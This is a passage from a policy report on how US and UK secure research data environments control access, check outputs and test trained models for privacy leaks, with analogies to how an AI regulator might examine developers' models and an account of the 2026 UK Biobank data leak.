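The polling firm SSRS surveyed more than 500 users of federal statistics in early 2026 for its *EMERGE Public Data User Survey Report* (2026), and 54% said that changes to federal data had had a major impact on their ability to do their jobs. The problems included delays and bottlenecks. But the survey covered federal data in general, and none of these sources measures whether the research data centers now approve fewer projects or check results less carefully. Losing so many people has probably affected the centers in some way.

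### The law and the penalties

Title 13 of the U.S. Code, which governs the Census Bureau, bars it from using people's answers for anything except statistical purposes, publishing anything that identifies a person or business, or letting anyone other than sworn staff examine individual records. The Bureau considers it a disclosure even to confirm that a particular company is in the data.

The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) protects information that a federal agency collects under a pledge to keep it confidential and use it only for statistical purposes. Congress passed the act in 2002 and replaced it with a revised version in the 2018 Evidence Act. CIPSEA allows agencies to appoint outside researchers as "agents", a term that includes people with Special Sworn Status. Agents face the same penalties as employees.

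Under CIPSEA, someone who wilfully discloses protected information, knowing that the law forbids it, faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both. Title 13 has the same maximum prison term, but its text still sets the maximum fine at $5,000. The Congressional Research Service's *Census Bureau Data* (2025) explains that a general law on federal fines may override that figure, and the Census Bureau tells researchers they could be fined up to $250,000. A separate law covers tax information, with largely the same criminal penalties.

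The Bureau also imposes its own penalties. If the economist emails a co-author a result that the Bureau would have cleared had she asked, the Bureau temporarily suspends her access for a first offence and normally sends a warning letter, copied to her head of department or dean. For a second offence, it bans her for a year from applying for new projects and usually writes to the president of her university. For a third, it bans her for life. If the email reveals confidential information, the Bureau immediately suspends her sworn status and can refer the case for prosecution.

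These lesser penalties are probably more effective than prosecution, which is unlikely, because a letter to a dean is easy to send and embarrassing for the researcher. The Bureau may also close a center temporarily or permanently after two breaches in twelve months, so everyone who works there has a reason to care whether others follow the rules.

### The statistical-purposes rule

Both laws restrict how anyone, including the government, may use the records. *Title 44* of the U.S. Code (2023), which contains CIPSEA, defines a statistical purpose as "the description, estimation, or analysis of the characteristics of groups", without identifying the people or organisations in them. Any other use of identifiable data is nonstatistical, including administrative, regulatory, law enforcement and adjudicatory uses that affect the rights, privileges or benefits of a particular respondent (the person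 or organisation the information is about). CIPSEA allows a nonstatistical disclosure only if the respondent gives informed consent, the head of the agency approves and no other law forbids it.

Suppose the economist notices that one factory seems to be paying less than the minimum wage. She may publish an estimate of how common underpayment is across the industry, if it passes review, and Congress may respond with a stricter law that costs the factory money. But she may not report the factory to the Labor Department, and the department may not use the factory's census records to fine it. Title 13 also prevents anyone from forcing the company to hand over its own copy of its census form, or from using that copy as evidence without the company's consent.

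A government that holds evidence of lawbreaking in its statistical data can justify not using it, because using it would soon make the data unreliable. A firm that underpays its workers has reason to hide this from an office that might pass its answers to an inspector. If enough firms did so, the wage statistics would be wrong and the inspectors would learn nothing either.

Congress wrote this reasoning into CIPSEA, finding that declining trust in confidentiality makes statistics less accurate and less complete, and that good economic statistics depend on businesses being willing to respond. The Census Bureau also tells researchers to avoid even the perception of a disclosure, because people who believe their answers will leak may stop giving them, even if nothing has leaked.

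The argument is plausible, but the findings include no measurements of how much accuracy would suffer. Tax returns are a partial counterexample. People file them knowing that the IRS can use them as evidence, and the Census Bureau still finds them valuable enough to build surveys on. But the IRS can demand a return, audit it and punish a false one, while a survey office depends much more on goodwill. The law reflects this difference by letting the Census Bureau receive tax records for statistical work but barring it from giving survey answers to the IRS for use against a taxpayer.

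An AI regulator would be in much the same position as the IRS. If it found that a model could help someone build a weapon, it would want to act against the model's developer, which the statistical-purposes rule forbids. It could copy the centers' rooms, terminals and logs, but it could not promise developers that its findings would never be used against them, the promise that encourages businesses to answer the census honestly. It would need the legal power to demand access and a way to check that the model in the room was the one the developer was using.

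## How do UK trusted research environments work?

Britain's trusted research environments (TREs) have many operators, including the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the National Health Service (NHS) and universities, whereas the US centers form a single network under the Census Bureau. TREs also vary more in design. In some, researchers work with individual records much as they would in the US. In others, they submit a program and see only the totals it produces.

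### From one room to many environments

The ONS research facility opened in 2004 as the Virtual Microdata Laboratory. A team of four ran it, and researchers booked sessions and travelled to a secure room, according to South and Corti in *Celebrating 21 years of the Secure Research Service (SRS)*. Ritchie wrote in a 2008 article that the laboratory used thin-client technology, as the US centers do.

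ONS renamed the laboratory the Secure Research Service in 2017. It now runs on a cloud platform and holds more than 140 datasets. The laboratory began with company surveys, but since 2018 a research programme called Administrative Data Research UK (ADR UK) has paid ONS to bring in records from other government departments. Researchers can now study people's schooling, court cases and time in prison, and one dataset links the health and education records of around 20 million children born in England. In July 2026 ONS counted 868 active projects.

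ONS had planned to move this work to a newer platform, the Integrated Data Service, which has more computing power and lets researchers link datasets themselves. But ONS later told users, in *Important update on the future of the Secure Research Service*, that the older service would continue indefinitely and that the newer one would take no new applications for outside research. The newer service's website had closed by October 2025, according to ADR UK's *ONS shares an update on the future of the Secure Research Service* (2025).

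Separate environments hold most health records. The NHS in England has a national secure data environment and 11 regional ones, according to evidence given to the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Innovation in the NHS* (2026) inquiry. It also has OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing family doctors' records. In Scotland, such environments are usually called "safe havens", and the Health Informatics Centre in Dundee runs one. Universities run some environments and also host secure rooms that connect to environments run by others.

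### Who accredits the custodian?

Bailie and Gong noted that the Five Safes never require a custodian to ask whether it is itself fit to control access. The Digital Economy Act 2017 makes an outside body, the UK Statistics Authority, responsible for that judgement. The Act lets public authorities share records for research in the public interest, but only if the Authority has accredited the project and everyone involved, including the "processor", the organisation that prepares the data or runs the environment. The processor must remove identifying details before an accredited researcher can use the data in a secure environment, according to the Authority's *Digital Economy Act* page. A panel set up by the Authority oversees accreditation decisions, using criteria that Parliament approved in 2018.

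To become an accredited processor, an organisation must show that it has adequate security and skilled staff. UK Statistics Authority staff review the evidence and visit the site, according to the Authority's *Digital Economy Act Accredited Processing Environments*. A public authority may process its own data, but it also needs accreditation.

The UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017* consultation, which ran until 23 October 2026, proposed new criteria for accrediting processors. A processor would keep its accreditation for up to five years, with periodic reassessments. It would have to accept audits, report even suspected breaches without undue delay, and disclose relevant past incidents, including those that led to no regulatory action. It would also have to block access from outside the UK and try to detect users who disguise their location.

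Researchers would need either a degree with training in research methods or two years' experience of applied research. They would also have to complete a course on handling data safely, sign a declaration and reapply after five years. Beginners could work under an accredited colleague. A reviewer who wanted to see the underlying data before a paper was published would also need full accreditation. Each new project needs its own approval, however experienced the researcher is.

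ADR UK's *Accessing data for research* notes that accredited researchers and projects go on a public register, so anyone can look up who has access and why. The Authority also publishes a register of processors that lists what each may do.

The main administrative penalty for misuse is loss of accreditation. The draft lists grounds such as lying on an application, breaking the terms of access, or negligently letting an unaccredited person reach identifiable data. The Authority could pass the names of suspended researchers to every accredited processor, so that someone who lost access in one environment could not apply to another without its processor knowing. A processor could lose its own accreditation for obstructing an audit. Anyone refused or suspended could appeal, but only to the Authority itself. The Act also makes some disclosures of personal information a criminal offence.

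An AI regulator could borrow the idea of accrediting the host. A developer that wanted to run the room where officials examined its model would first have to satisfy an independent body, and would have to let that body inspect the room. But the British arrangement has two weaknesses that would matter more for AI regulation. The Act permits public authorities to share data but does not require them to, so access is usually at the holder's discretion, as at the Census Bureau. The Authority is also not fully separate from one of the bodies it accredits, ONS, which is its executive office.

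### A shared specification

The accreditation criteria leave many engineering decisions to operators. Operators used to interpret a range of laws and guidelines in their own ways, so researchers who moved between environments met different rules. Staff from several TREs therefore wrote the Standard Architecture for Trusted Research Environments (SATRE), a common list of what an environment should do. The first version, *SATRE* (2023), had 160 statements. An environment had to meet the 75 mandatory ones to comply, and the rest were recommended or optional.

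Several mandatory statements in the current specification address ways data could escape. The environment must block outgoing internet connections by default and stop users from copying data out through the clipboard. It must encrypt stored data, keep projects separate, and give each person their own account with a second login check, such as a code sent to a phone. Nobody may open a dataset without the agreement of its data controller, the organisation legally responsible for it.

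The operator also needs a written process for checking results and a policy for files that people cannot check by eye. These include very large files of numbers, such as a trained model's weights. The operator may refuse to release them.

Some of SATRE's other gradings are surprisingly lenient. It recommends, but does not require, recording who opened which dataset and when, although without this record an operator would struggle to identify someone who had looked up a neighbour. It also only recommends hiring people to try to break in and telling the public about incidents and near misses. Physical protection, such as stopping someone from photographing the screen, is optional.

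SATRE encourages operators to evaluate themselves and provides a spreadsheet for doing so, so a claim of compliance may be the operator's own opinion. It is still more useful than a claim to be "Five Safes compliant", because an outsider can check whether a server blocks outgoing connections.

### The supervised room

The specification allows several designs. To see how much they differ, suppose a researcher wants to know whether people with asthma who stop collecting their inhalers are more likely to end up in hospital. She has approval, and the patients' names have already been removed from the records.

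In the oldest design, a researcher books a desk in a secure room. ADR UK's *Data access across the UK* lists safe rooms in all four nations, along with SafePods, small secure rooms mostly at universities. The researcher logs in and sees a row for each patient. If one patient appears to have collected forty inhalers in a month, she can check that person's other prescriptions to judge whether the figure is a typing error. She can try different statistical models without asking permission, but staff become involved when she wants to take a result away.

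The custodian has to trust the researcher not to memorise or note down anything about a person she recognises. It doesn't have to trust her with much else, because its own staff or a host institution controls access to the room and the equipment.

This design hinders work that needs many short sessions or outside material. A researcher who thinks of a better model after leaving the room has to wait for her next booking to try it. If she finds an unfamiliar drug code, she can't look it up online on the same machine. Someone who lives far from the nearest room may never try their more speculative ideas.

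### The remote desktop

With a remote desktop, the researcher sees the same rows and uses the same software as in the room, but from her own computer. The files stay on the server.

ONS decides where researchers can use each dataset, and its *Service updates* sets out four levels of access. Researchers can use Level 0 datasets only in a safe room. Level 1 adds SafePods, Level 2 adds the researcher's office, and Level 3 adds their home. For office or home access, the researcher's employer must sign an agreement with ONS and meet its security standards. The University of Dundee's *Secure access data assured organisational connectivity* requires researchers to use only an approved work device, to connect from home through the university's secure network, and to work only at the address they have registered. They can log in at any hour, free of charge.

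The custodian now depends on people it doesn't employ. The university has to keep the laptop secure, and the researcher has to keep her family and visitors away from the screen. Dundee's rules ban phones during a session except to receive the login code, so a phone with a camera is probably on the desk when the session begins. SATRE allows for the fact that operators cannot rule out photographs and calls only for reasonable precautions against data leaving the environment.

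This design is the best of the three for open-ended exploration because the researcher can follow up an idea as soon as she has it. However, ONS makes some datasets available only in the more secure rooms. If her asthma study needed any of those datasets, she would probably have to travel to use them.

### Sending code to the records

In remote execution, the researcher never sees a record. Long-standing examples include the Luxembourg Income Study and an Australian system called RADL. OpenSAFELY uses remote execution for the family doctors' records of more than 58 million people in England, linked to other sources. The Bennett Institute's *The 'Five Safes' Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* describes how OpenSAFELY works.

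The researcher first applies to NHS England, explaining her question, her methods and which datasets she needs. She also has to show that she can write well-documented code, since she will work entirely through code. She then writes a program that defines who has asthma, what counts as stopping an inhaler and which hospital admissions to include. OpenSAFELY generates dummy data, which consists of records of invented patients in the right format. She runs the program on this data and fixes whatever breaks.

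Once the program works, the researcher submits it to run on the real records, which stay on the servers of the companies that supply doctors' record systems. The program builds a file with one row per patient, analyses it, and produces totals and estimates. She can't open the file, but she can log in to a remote desktop that shows her only the aggregated results. Two people independently check anything she wants to release.

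OpenSAFELY publishes a log of all the code that runs on patient records, and the code itself becomes public within a year. A journalist, or a patient with some technical knowledge, can then compare the approved purpose of the asthma study with the program that ran. In the other two designs, outsiders mostly have to rely on the operator's account of what researchers did.

Researchers no longer see patients' records, but some other people still do. Developers at the record companies must handle the raw data to keep doctors' systems working. A few OpenSAFELY engineers can see the database with identifying details removed or replaced by codes, and a few staff can open the files that researchers' programs create. The custodian has to trust all of these people and the software that limits what a program can do.

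OpenSAFELY can trust the researcher less, but it still has to trust her to some extent. She could write a program to count hospital admissions among women of a certain age with a rare disease in a small area, and learn something about one person. OpenSAFELY makes this harder by restricting her to variables prepared in advance. The checkers should refuse to release such a count, but she may already have seen it on the secure screen. The main deterrent is then the public log, which shows what she asked.

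The drawback is that the researcher can't browse the real patient records. If the average number of inhalers seems too high, she can't look for a patient recorded as having forty. She has to guess the cause and write code to test her guess. The invented patients are of limited help because they contain only the oddities that somebody thought to include. If she needs a variable outside the prepared set, she has to wait until someone adds it.

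Statistical offices have also objected that designs of this kind add to their checking work. A researcher may send a script, find that the model isn't the best one, and send another. sdcTools' *Remote access issues* points out that the office has to check the results of every script because it can't tell which will be the last. OpenSAFELY avoids much of that work by letting researchers read aggregated results inside the environment, so checkers need to review only the results that leave it.

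An AI regulator could send tests to a developer's model in much the same way, without seeing the weights. This would suit a known test, such as a fixed set of questions about making a weapon. It would be much less suitable for finding unforeseen faults, because the regulator would want to examine odd results and decide what to try next. A public log would also cause trouble during an investigation, because it would reveal the tests to the developer. Publishing the code a year later would help only if the developer, as host, couldn't read it in the meantime.

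### The Health Data Research Service in 2026

The government set up the Health Data Research Service (HDRS) in 2025 because researchers had to apply to too many places for NHS data. It is a government-owned company that will offer a "single front door" to linked records from across the UK, according to the OECD's *UK Health Data Research Service (HDRS)* (2026). The government has committed £500 million over five years, and Wellcome, a charitable foundation, another £100 million. Melanie Ivarsson, the chief executive, told the Science and Technology Committee in June 2026 that she had heard of researchers who had a child or two, took full maternity leave, and still had no data when they returned. She hopes to cut the wait from months or years to weeks.

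HDRS plans to connect the existing environments that hold the records rather than gather everything into one database. Its chair, Nicola Blackwood, told the committee that the public is understandably uncomfortable with a single database and that newer technology makes one unnecessary. Ivarsson described the starting position as a reading library, not a lending library. Researchers may train AI models on the records, but only inside a TRE with an airlock, where HDRS would audit all activity and review any output before release.

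Accounts differ on how far the service has got. BioCentury's *HDRS launches as a single front door to U.K. health data* (2026) reported that it launched in July. A month earlier, Blackwood had said of its access point, "We have not built it yet", and the organisation had nine staff. On 6 December, HDRS's *Connecting data to accelerate research into cutting-edge treatments* (2026) still described the service as under construction. It therefore seems that an organisation and a programme of work launched in July, without the access point. The December announcement included £7.2 million for eleven projects, alongside 43 others to improve the underlying technology. One of the eleven will compare children's treatment across fourteen hospitals and prepare the way for a national network of secure environments for paediatric data.

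Connecting environments makes common standards more important, because a project that uses several environments is only as secure as the weakest one. DARE UK's *SATRE 2.0 is here* describes the main addition in SATRE 2.0 as a new set of statements on federations, which are groups of connected environments. Members of a federation must agree on what counts as a safe output, minimum standards for encryption, and how to respond jointly to incidents. They must also tell one another about incidents that could affect other members. These rules apply only to environments that choose to adopt SATRE and join a federation.

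In April 2026, after the leaks of UK Biobank data, the PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean* argued that HDRS should set consistent requirements for everyone who holds health data. It pointed to the European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that applies such safeguards across the whole system. Ivarsson also wants consistent standards, but said she did not want uniformity for its own sake. When a committee member asked whether HDRS had the powers to deal with inconsistent standards, she replied that it had a mandate to examine the whole system and make recommendations.

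A recommendation alone may not change the rules of an environment that has its own managers and approval process and answers to its local public. HDRS may have more influence through its budget. About half of its first-year money goes to maintaining existing infrastructure, including the regional environments, and HDRS could make further funding depend on meeting a common standard. That influence may not last, because the present funding covers five years and HDRS is supposed to support itself from about 2030 by charging for its services.

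## How are results checked before they leave?

Every file that leaves a controlled environment must pass through its airlock, where a reviewer, usually called an output checker, either releases it or returns it for changes. The checker looks for anything an outsider could use to learn confidential information about a person or firm.

Northern Ireland's Honest Broker Service for health records allows its checkers up to 20 working days to review results, or five for a conference abstract (HBS, 2026).

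Checkers look for mistakes, not fraud. Ritchie (2023), in *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking*, leaves deliberate smuggling to the controls on people.

### Small counts, zeros and dominant firms

The most familiar rule sets a minimum number of people or firms behind each figure. If a table gives the combined sales of two firms, each can subtract its own sales and learn the other's. With three firms, none can do this alone. Textbooks therefore use a threshold of 3, which Ritchie calls the only value with a clear statistical justification. Most organisations use 5 or 10 to leave a margin for error. HBS requires at least 10, counting the actual people in the data rather than the weighted total. Survey offices often weight their results so that each respondent stands for many others, so a published count of 4,000 might come from only two respondents.

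A zero in a table can reveal more than a small count can. If a table shows that nobody in a village earns over £45,000, readers learn an upper limit on every resident's earnings. Statisticians call this class disclosure. HBS allows a zero only if it is "structural", meaning that no other value was possible. For example, nobody born without a particular organ can have cancer of that organ.

A figure can also pass the minimum count and still reveal one firm's data. Suppose twelve firms in a town have total sales of £100 million. The largest sells £80 million, the second-largest £13 million and the other ten £7 million between them. The second-largest firm can subtract its own sales from the published total and work out that the largest sells at most £87 million, which is within 9% of the true figure.

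Checkers use two dominance rules to catch this. Under the NK rule, the largest N contributors must account for less than K per cent of the total. If N is 2 and K is 90, the town's total fails, because the top two firms have 93% of it. The p% rule limits how closely competitors could estimate the largest value. *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs* (Preen, Albashir and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which the contributors outside the top three must together account for at least p per cent of the largest value. The other nine firms' £4 million is only 5% of £80 million, so the total fails if p is 10. This version protects the largest firm even if the next two pool their figures. A more common version leaves out only the top two. To apply either rule, a checker needs the underlying data or a report on it, as well as the total.

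Regression results need much less attention, because each estimate usually combines data from everyone in the study. Checkers mainly look at the residual degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations minus the number of estimated quantities. If those two numbers are nearly equal, the model may be little more than the original data in another form.

The table gives these rules as formulas, with the default values from the checking software that Preen and colleagues describe. An environment can change these defaults. In the formulas, n is the number of contributors; x₁ is the largest contribution, x₂ the next largest, and so on; T is the total of all contributions; and k is the number of estimated coefficients.

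| Check | A result passes if | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum count | n ≥ t | t = 10 |
| NK dominance | x₁ + … + x_N < K × T | N = 2, K = 90% |
| p% dominance | x₄ + … + xₙ ≥ p × x₁ | p = 10% |
| Residual degrees of freedom | n − k ≥ d | d = 10 |

Researchers use too many kinds of statistics for each to have its own rules, so Ritchie's guide sorts them into fourteen groups, or "statbarns", by how they could reveal data. Pie charts and histograms belong with tables of counts, because a reader can turn them back into counts. Highest and lowest values have their own group, since each may be one person's exact figure. The guide classes six groups as "safe", including the one for regression coefficients, so checkers can spend most of their time on the others.

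### Two safe results that are unsafe together

Suppose a researcher reports that 25 staff earn an average of £40,000. She then excludes one person as unusual and reports an average of £39,000 for the other 24. The 25 staff earn £1,000,000 in total (25 × £40,000) and the 24 earn £936,000 (24 × £39,000), so the excluded person earns £64,000.

Each average is based on more than ten people, so both pass the minimum count. But subtracting one result from the other reveals one person's value, which statisticians call disclosure by differencing. In general, if m is the average for all n people and m′ is the average without one of them, that person's value is n × m − (n − 1) × m′.

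To prevent this, a checker can count the people who are in one result but not the other, and treat them as a cell in a table. The count should be either zero or no smaller than the threshold, but here it is one. Rounding also helps. If the researcher had rounded both averages to the nearest thousand pounds, a reader could conclude only that the missing person earned between £39,500 and £88,500.

These pairs are hard to find because dropping an outlier is normal practice, and the two results may reach the airlock months apart, perhaps from different researchers working on the same data. A checker would have to compare each new table with everything the environment has ever released. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, the final report by Smith, Albashir and colleagues on a British output-checking project, calls differencing "a major headache for all TREs" and says that it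 has no satisfactory solution. The report suggests that a detailed register of how researchers have used each dataset might one day let software search for risky combinations.

### Fixed rules or a trained reviewer's judgement

Rules-based checking blocks any result that misses a threshold, whatever the circumstances. Everyone knows in advance what will be blocked, and a computer can do the checking. This suits a statistical office that publishes the same tables every month. But any threshold will block some harmless results and let through some harmful ones. A strict ban on zeros would block the table about cancer of a missing organ, and a rule that ignored zeros would release the one about the village.

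Most large British environments outside Northern Ireland use principles-based checking instead. The thresholds are a starting point, and a researcher can ask for an exception if she can show that the result reveals nothing confidential, that it is important, and that the request is unusual. The checker makes the final decision. Researchers and checkers both need training because they have no fixed rule for settling disagreements.

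Ritchie recommends that checkers release a result unless they can describe a plausible chain of events that would lead to harm. His example is a chart of age against hourly pay, based on data from 2002, in which one 19-year-old, who might be a footballer, earns about £70 an hour. A cautious checker could keep inventing ways for someone to recognise him and never approve anything. Ritchie would release the chart because anyone trying to identify the 19-year-old would have very little information to work with.

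This is sensible for most research, but more chains of events become plausible as AI agents get better at identifying people, so checkers who use Ritchie's test need to keep revising what they count as plausible.

He also accepts that a harmless result can look harmful. He imagines a street survey in Cardiff that found only one supporter of independence among people who don't speak Welsh. The table doesn't identify that person, but a reader may think they know who it is and complain. A checker can reasonably ask the researcher to merge the categories.

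An AI regulator would have reason to prefer fixed rules. If an AI developer's staff controlled the airlock, they could use their discretion to delay or block an embarrassing result. Rules agreed in advance would stop some harmless results from leaving, but they would be harder for the developer to abuse.

### What the SACRO software does

The SACRO project (Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs) built free software that automates the routine part of the checking. A researcher types "acro" before an ordinary command in Python, R or Stata. The software produces the table and lists which cells fail which rules. She can then redesign the table, have the software blank out those cells, or ask for an exception. A separate program shows the checker each result, with the problem cells in red and the researcher's comments alongside, and records the checker's decision.

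The software checks only whether a figure meets the environment's numerical limits. Preen and colleagues stress that a "pass" does not certify that a result is safe to publish. People still have to consider the context, examine types of output that the software doesn't support, and judge requests for exceptions. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher justifies a request with "Trust me, I'm a professor!" The software records this comment, but a person has to refuse the request. People also have to look for differencing, because the software does not compare tables.

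The project also consulted the public, who wanted automation to add to staff's checks, not replace staff. SACRO's *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023) sets out principles for this, which organisations including the Office for National Statistics and OpenSAFELY adopted.

The developers have not published a figure for the time saved. In 2023, Smith and colleagues reported that checking could take more than ten days at some of the busier environments, and usually longer for machine-learning models. They listed checking speed among the things still to be measured. The best evidence so far is on accuracy. Staff at the Grampian Data Safe Haven in Scotland ran the software on results from old projects and found that it matched a human checker, although the report does not give the number of results they tested. Instant feedback probably saves some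 time, since researchers can fix obvious problems before they submit anything. But the slowest cases are probably the unusual ones, which still go to a person.

### When the result is a trained model

Suppose a researcher uses patients' records to train a model that predicts which people with asthma will need hospital treatment. She wants to take the model out so that doctors can use it. A table of the model's accuracy can go through the normal checks, but the model itself can't.

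*Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* (Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues, 2021) describes the file as containing the model's structure, the numbers it learned, and often settings such as the names of the variables. Even a simple model usually has too many numbers for a person to read, and reading them wouldn't help much. A checker can see that a table cell with a count of one is a problem, but no single number in a neural network means "this patient had asthma". The numbers together may still let someone work that out.

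Some models contain patients' records by design. A nearest-neighbour model makes a prediction about a new patient by finding the most similar past patients, so the model file has to include their records. Other models can end up containing something close to a record. A decision tree sorts patients by a series of questions, such as whether they are over 60 and whether they smoke, until it reaches a small group with similar outcomes. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (Smith, Preen and colleagues, 2022) points out that the usual software allows a group of one unless the researcher changes the setting. The tree then has the same fault as a table with a count of one, but the fault may be hidden among thousands of branches.

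Neural networks don't store records in this way, but they can still memorise them. A network with many adjustable numbers and few patients to learn from may fit both the general pattern and the details of individual patients. Researchers normally try to avoid this overfitting because it makes the model perform badly on new patients. Avoiding it also reduces, but doesn't remove, the privacy risk.

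*Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data* raises the possibility that a dishonest researcher might hide data in a model on purpose. It also warns that a trained model may legally count as personal data, because models can leak their training data.

### Testing whether a model remembers someone

Checkers can't inspect a model by reading it, so they have to attack it. The most common attack, membership inference, tests whether a particular person's record was in the training data. It works because models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. The tester gives the model some records from the training data and some similar records that weren't in it, then uses the model's answers to try to tell them apart. If the tester does much better than chance, the model is leaking information about whose records were in the training data.

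The fact that someone's record is in the training data can itself be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on cancer patients, anyone who can show that a politician's record was used learns that the politician was diagnosed with cancer.

In a related attack, attribute inference, the attacker knows everything in a person's record except one fact, such as whether they smoke, and tries both answers to see which makes the model more confident. A good model will allow some correct guesses about anyone, because smoking is associated with certain illnesses. Smith, Preen and colleagues therefore count correct guesses as a leak only if they are more common for people in the training data than for people outside it.

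An attack's average success rate can understate the risk to the most exposed people. In one experiment, an attack was set to wrongly flag only one in a thousand records that were not in the training data. It identified 4% of the training records overall, but it identified the most exposed record 99.9% of the time. Disclosure checkers are used to this problem because one unsafe cell is enough to fail a table, but machine-learning researchers have more often reported an attack's average success rate.

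When Jefferson and colleagues interviewed staff at 14 British and six foreign environments, they found no mature process for checking models at any of them. Some have since made progress. The Health Informatics Centre in Dundee, for example, warns researchers in its *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* that staff may run membership inference attacks on a model before releasing it. But *Machine learning models in trusted research environments* still describes such checking as "very much a specialist activity".

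### The GRAIMATTER recommendations

GRAIMATTER was an eight-month British project on how secure research environments should handle requests to take out trained models. Its conclusions appear in DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022).

The project recommends starting the work long before a researcher asks to release a model. She and the environment should discuss the risks when she applies, and the committees that approve her research should know that she plans to take out a model. The environment should also withhold some of the data from her, so that its staff can later use those records for comparison when they attack the model. Reel, Cole and Jefferson, who worked on the project, also recommend versions of the training software that restrict risky settings. The SACRO project later developed such tools, which can warn a researcher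 about a risky setting before she spends weeks training a model that won't be released.

Before releasing a model, staff should run a range of simulated attacks on it. Models that store records, such as nearest-neighbour models, need extra protection, as do large neural networks. The researcher could train them on grouped data, for example, or apply differential privacy by adding random noise during training. The environment should keep a copy of the software that produced the model so that auditors can reproduce it.

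Some models will remain too risky to hand over. One alternative is to let people send the model a limited number of questions without giving them the file. GRAIMATTER recommends a contract setting out who is responsible for the limits, and an outside party to test them. The tests are necessary because an attacker can open more than one account. The AI company Anthropic reported in 2026 that people trying to copy its models' abilities had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

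Many environments would struggle to carry out the recommendations, which are thorough but call for machine-learning experts on staff, new courses for researchers and committees, and more computing power. GRAIMATTER suggests charging researchers for the extra work and outsourcing the most technical parts, which would help large projects more than small ones.

### What a failed attack proves

If staff attack a model and learn nothing, the model may be safe, or the attack may have been too weak. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, November 2026) argues that nobody has a proper way to tell which.

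They were responding to draft anonymisation guidelines published in July 2026 by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. European data protection law does not apply to anonymous information, so whether a model counts as anonymous determines whether the law applies to it. Under the draft, that can depend on who might get hold of the model and what else they know. The chance of identification must be insignificant for every individual in the data. Organisations should document their tests, according to the draft, but it contains no guidance on how to design a test or establish that it works.

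Brännvall and colleagues show why this matters with a simple calculation. Suppose a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand, and staff try it on 1,000 training records. They should expect one flag by chance even if the model leaks nothing, so they would need at least four for the result to stand out. Even if the test catches every leaking record, roughly four to seven people's records would have to be leaking, depending on the assumptions, to give a 95% chance of four flags. If it catches only one in ten, about 67 people could be exposed before the test reliably detected a leak. Staff could therefore truthfully report finding no leak in a model that fails the legal standard.

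The paper's main proposal is to treat these tests like laboratory measurements. A laboratory that tests meat for drug residues first has to show how small an amount its method can detect and how often the method is wrong. Similarly, the developer of a privacy test would try it on models with known leaks and publish its detection limit, bias and uncertainty. Those running the test should also be sufficiently independent of those who decide on the release.

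By that standard, most methods in use fall short. Britain's privacy regulator requires a "motivated intruder" test, in which a reasonably competent person tries to identify someone using public resources, but its guidance does not explain how to validate the test. GRAIMATTER recommends confidence intervals where possible, but the paper describing the SACRO project's machine-learning tools doesn't report any. The 2020 paper on ML Privacy Meter, another tool for membership inference, doesn't report a validation. Findata, the Finnish authority for research use of health data, relies partly on a 28-question form, and one of the questions is whether anyone has tested the model against attacks.

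One exception is Anonymeter, a tool for testing artificial datasets. Its developers planted copies of real records in the data and checked that the measured risk rose with the number of copies. It mostly did, but one of the three attacks gave misleading results on two of the datasets, which users would have had no reason to suspect without this check.

Weak tests can also exaggerate the danger. The SACRO project's final report mentions two 2023 studies which found that researchers had often greatly overstated the success of membership inference. An environment that relied on such results might refuse to release a useful, harmless model. This is another reason to validate the tests, since a checker needs to know whether they overstate or understate the risk.

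*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* is a position paper with no new experiments, and it acknowledges a serious difficulty with its proposal. An attack that works well on one model may work badly on another, whereas a laboratory can expect the next sample of meat to behave much like the last. The paper suggests planting a few invented, unusual records in the training data of the model the researcher wants to release. If the attack can't find even those, its failure to find real patients means little. If it does find them, the checker still has to assume that the real patients most at risk resemble the invented ones.

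Differential privacy avoids this problem because its mathematical guarantee covers even attacks that nobody has invented yet. That is valuable because nobody can recall a file once it has been released. However, the added noise makes the model less accurate, and developers of large models often add so little that the guarantee is very weak. The checker then has to rely on tests and run them before the environment deletes the training data.

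## Have these controls held, and what do they cost?

UK Biobank moved most of its researchers onto an online platform in 2024, but nobody checked the files they took out. In April 2026, its volunteers' records appeared for sale on Xianyu, Alibaba's consumer-to-consumer marketplace in China. UK Biobank's board set up an Oversight Committee to investigate, and the committee's report came out in June (UK Biobank, 2026).

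### Three listings on a shopping site

On 14 April an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank about one of the listings. Staff searched the site and found more than 160, from about 100 sellers. Most offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone could download for free. Three appeared to offer records of individual volunteers, and the first advertised tables covering all 500,000 volunteers, including coded diagnoses. The data did not include names, addresses or NHS numbers. But according to Times Higher Education's *UK Biobank access suspended after major health data breach* (2026), the technology minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament that they could include month and year of birth, socioeconomic status and lifestyle habits. Only weeks earlier, the *Guardian* had used a month and year of birth to find a volunteer's diagnoses.

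Staff posed as buyers and got screenshots from the first seller, which they used to trace the data to an approved project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said that a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login, then exported and advertised the data. At Tongji Hospital, a temporary employee had done much the same through another registered researcher's account.

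The remaining case is unexplained. The listing showed coded identifiers that UK Biobank had issued to a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset the hospital obtained from the seller came from a different project, led by the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. UK Biobank banned Beijing Chao-Yang and its partner, the China-Japan Union Hospital, but may reconsider when the investigation ends. It also banned Second Xiangya and Tongji.

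The platform had a technical block on downloads, which UK Biobank applied in August 2024 to every file it supplied. Researchers could still download files they had made themselves, because they needed to take away their results. Only a rule, backed by training, stopped them from putting volunteers' records in those files. UK Biobank believes the people behind all three listings altered the data and then exported them in this way.

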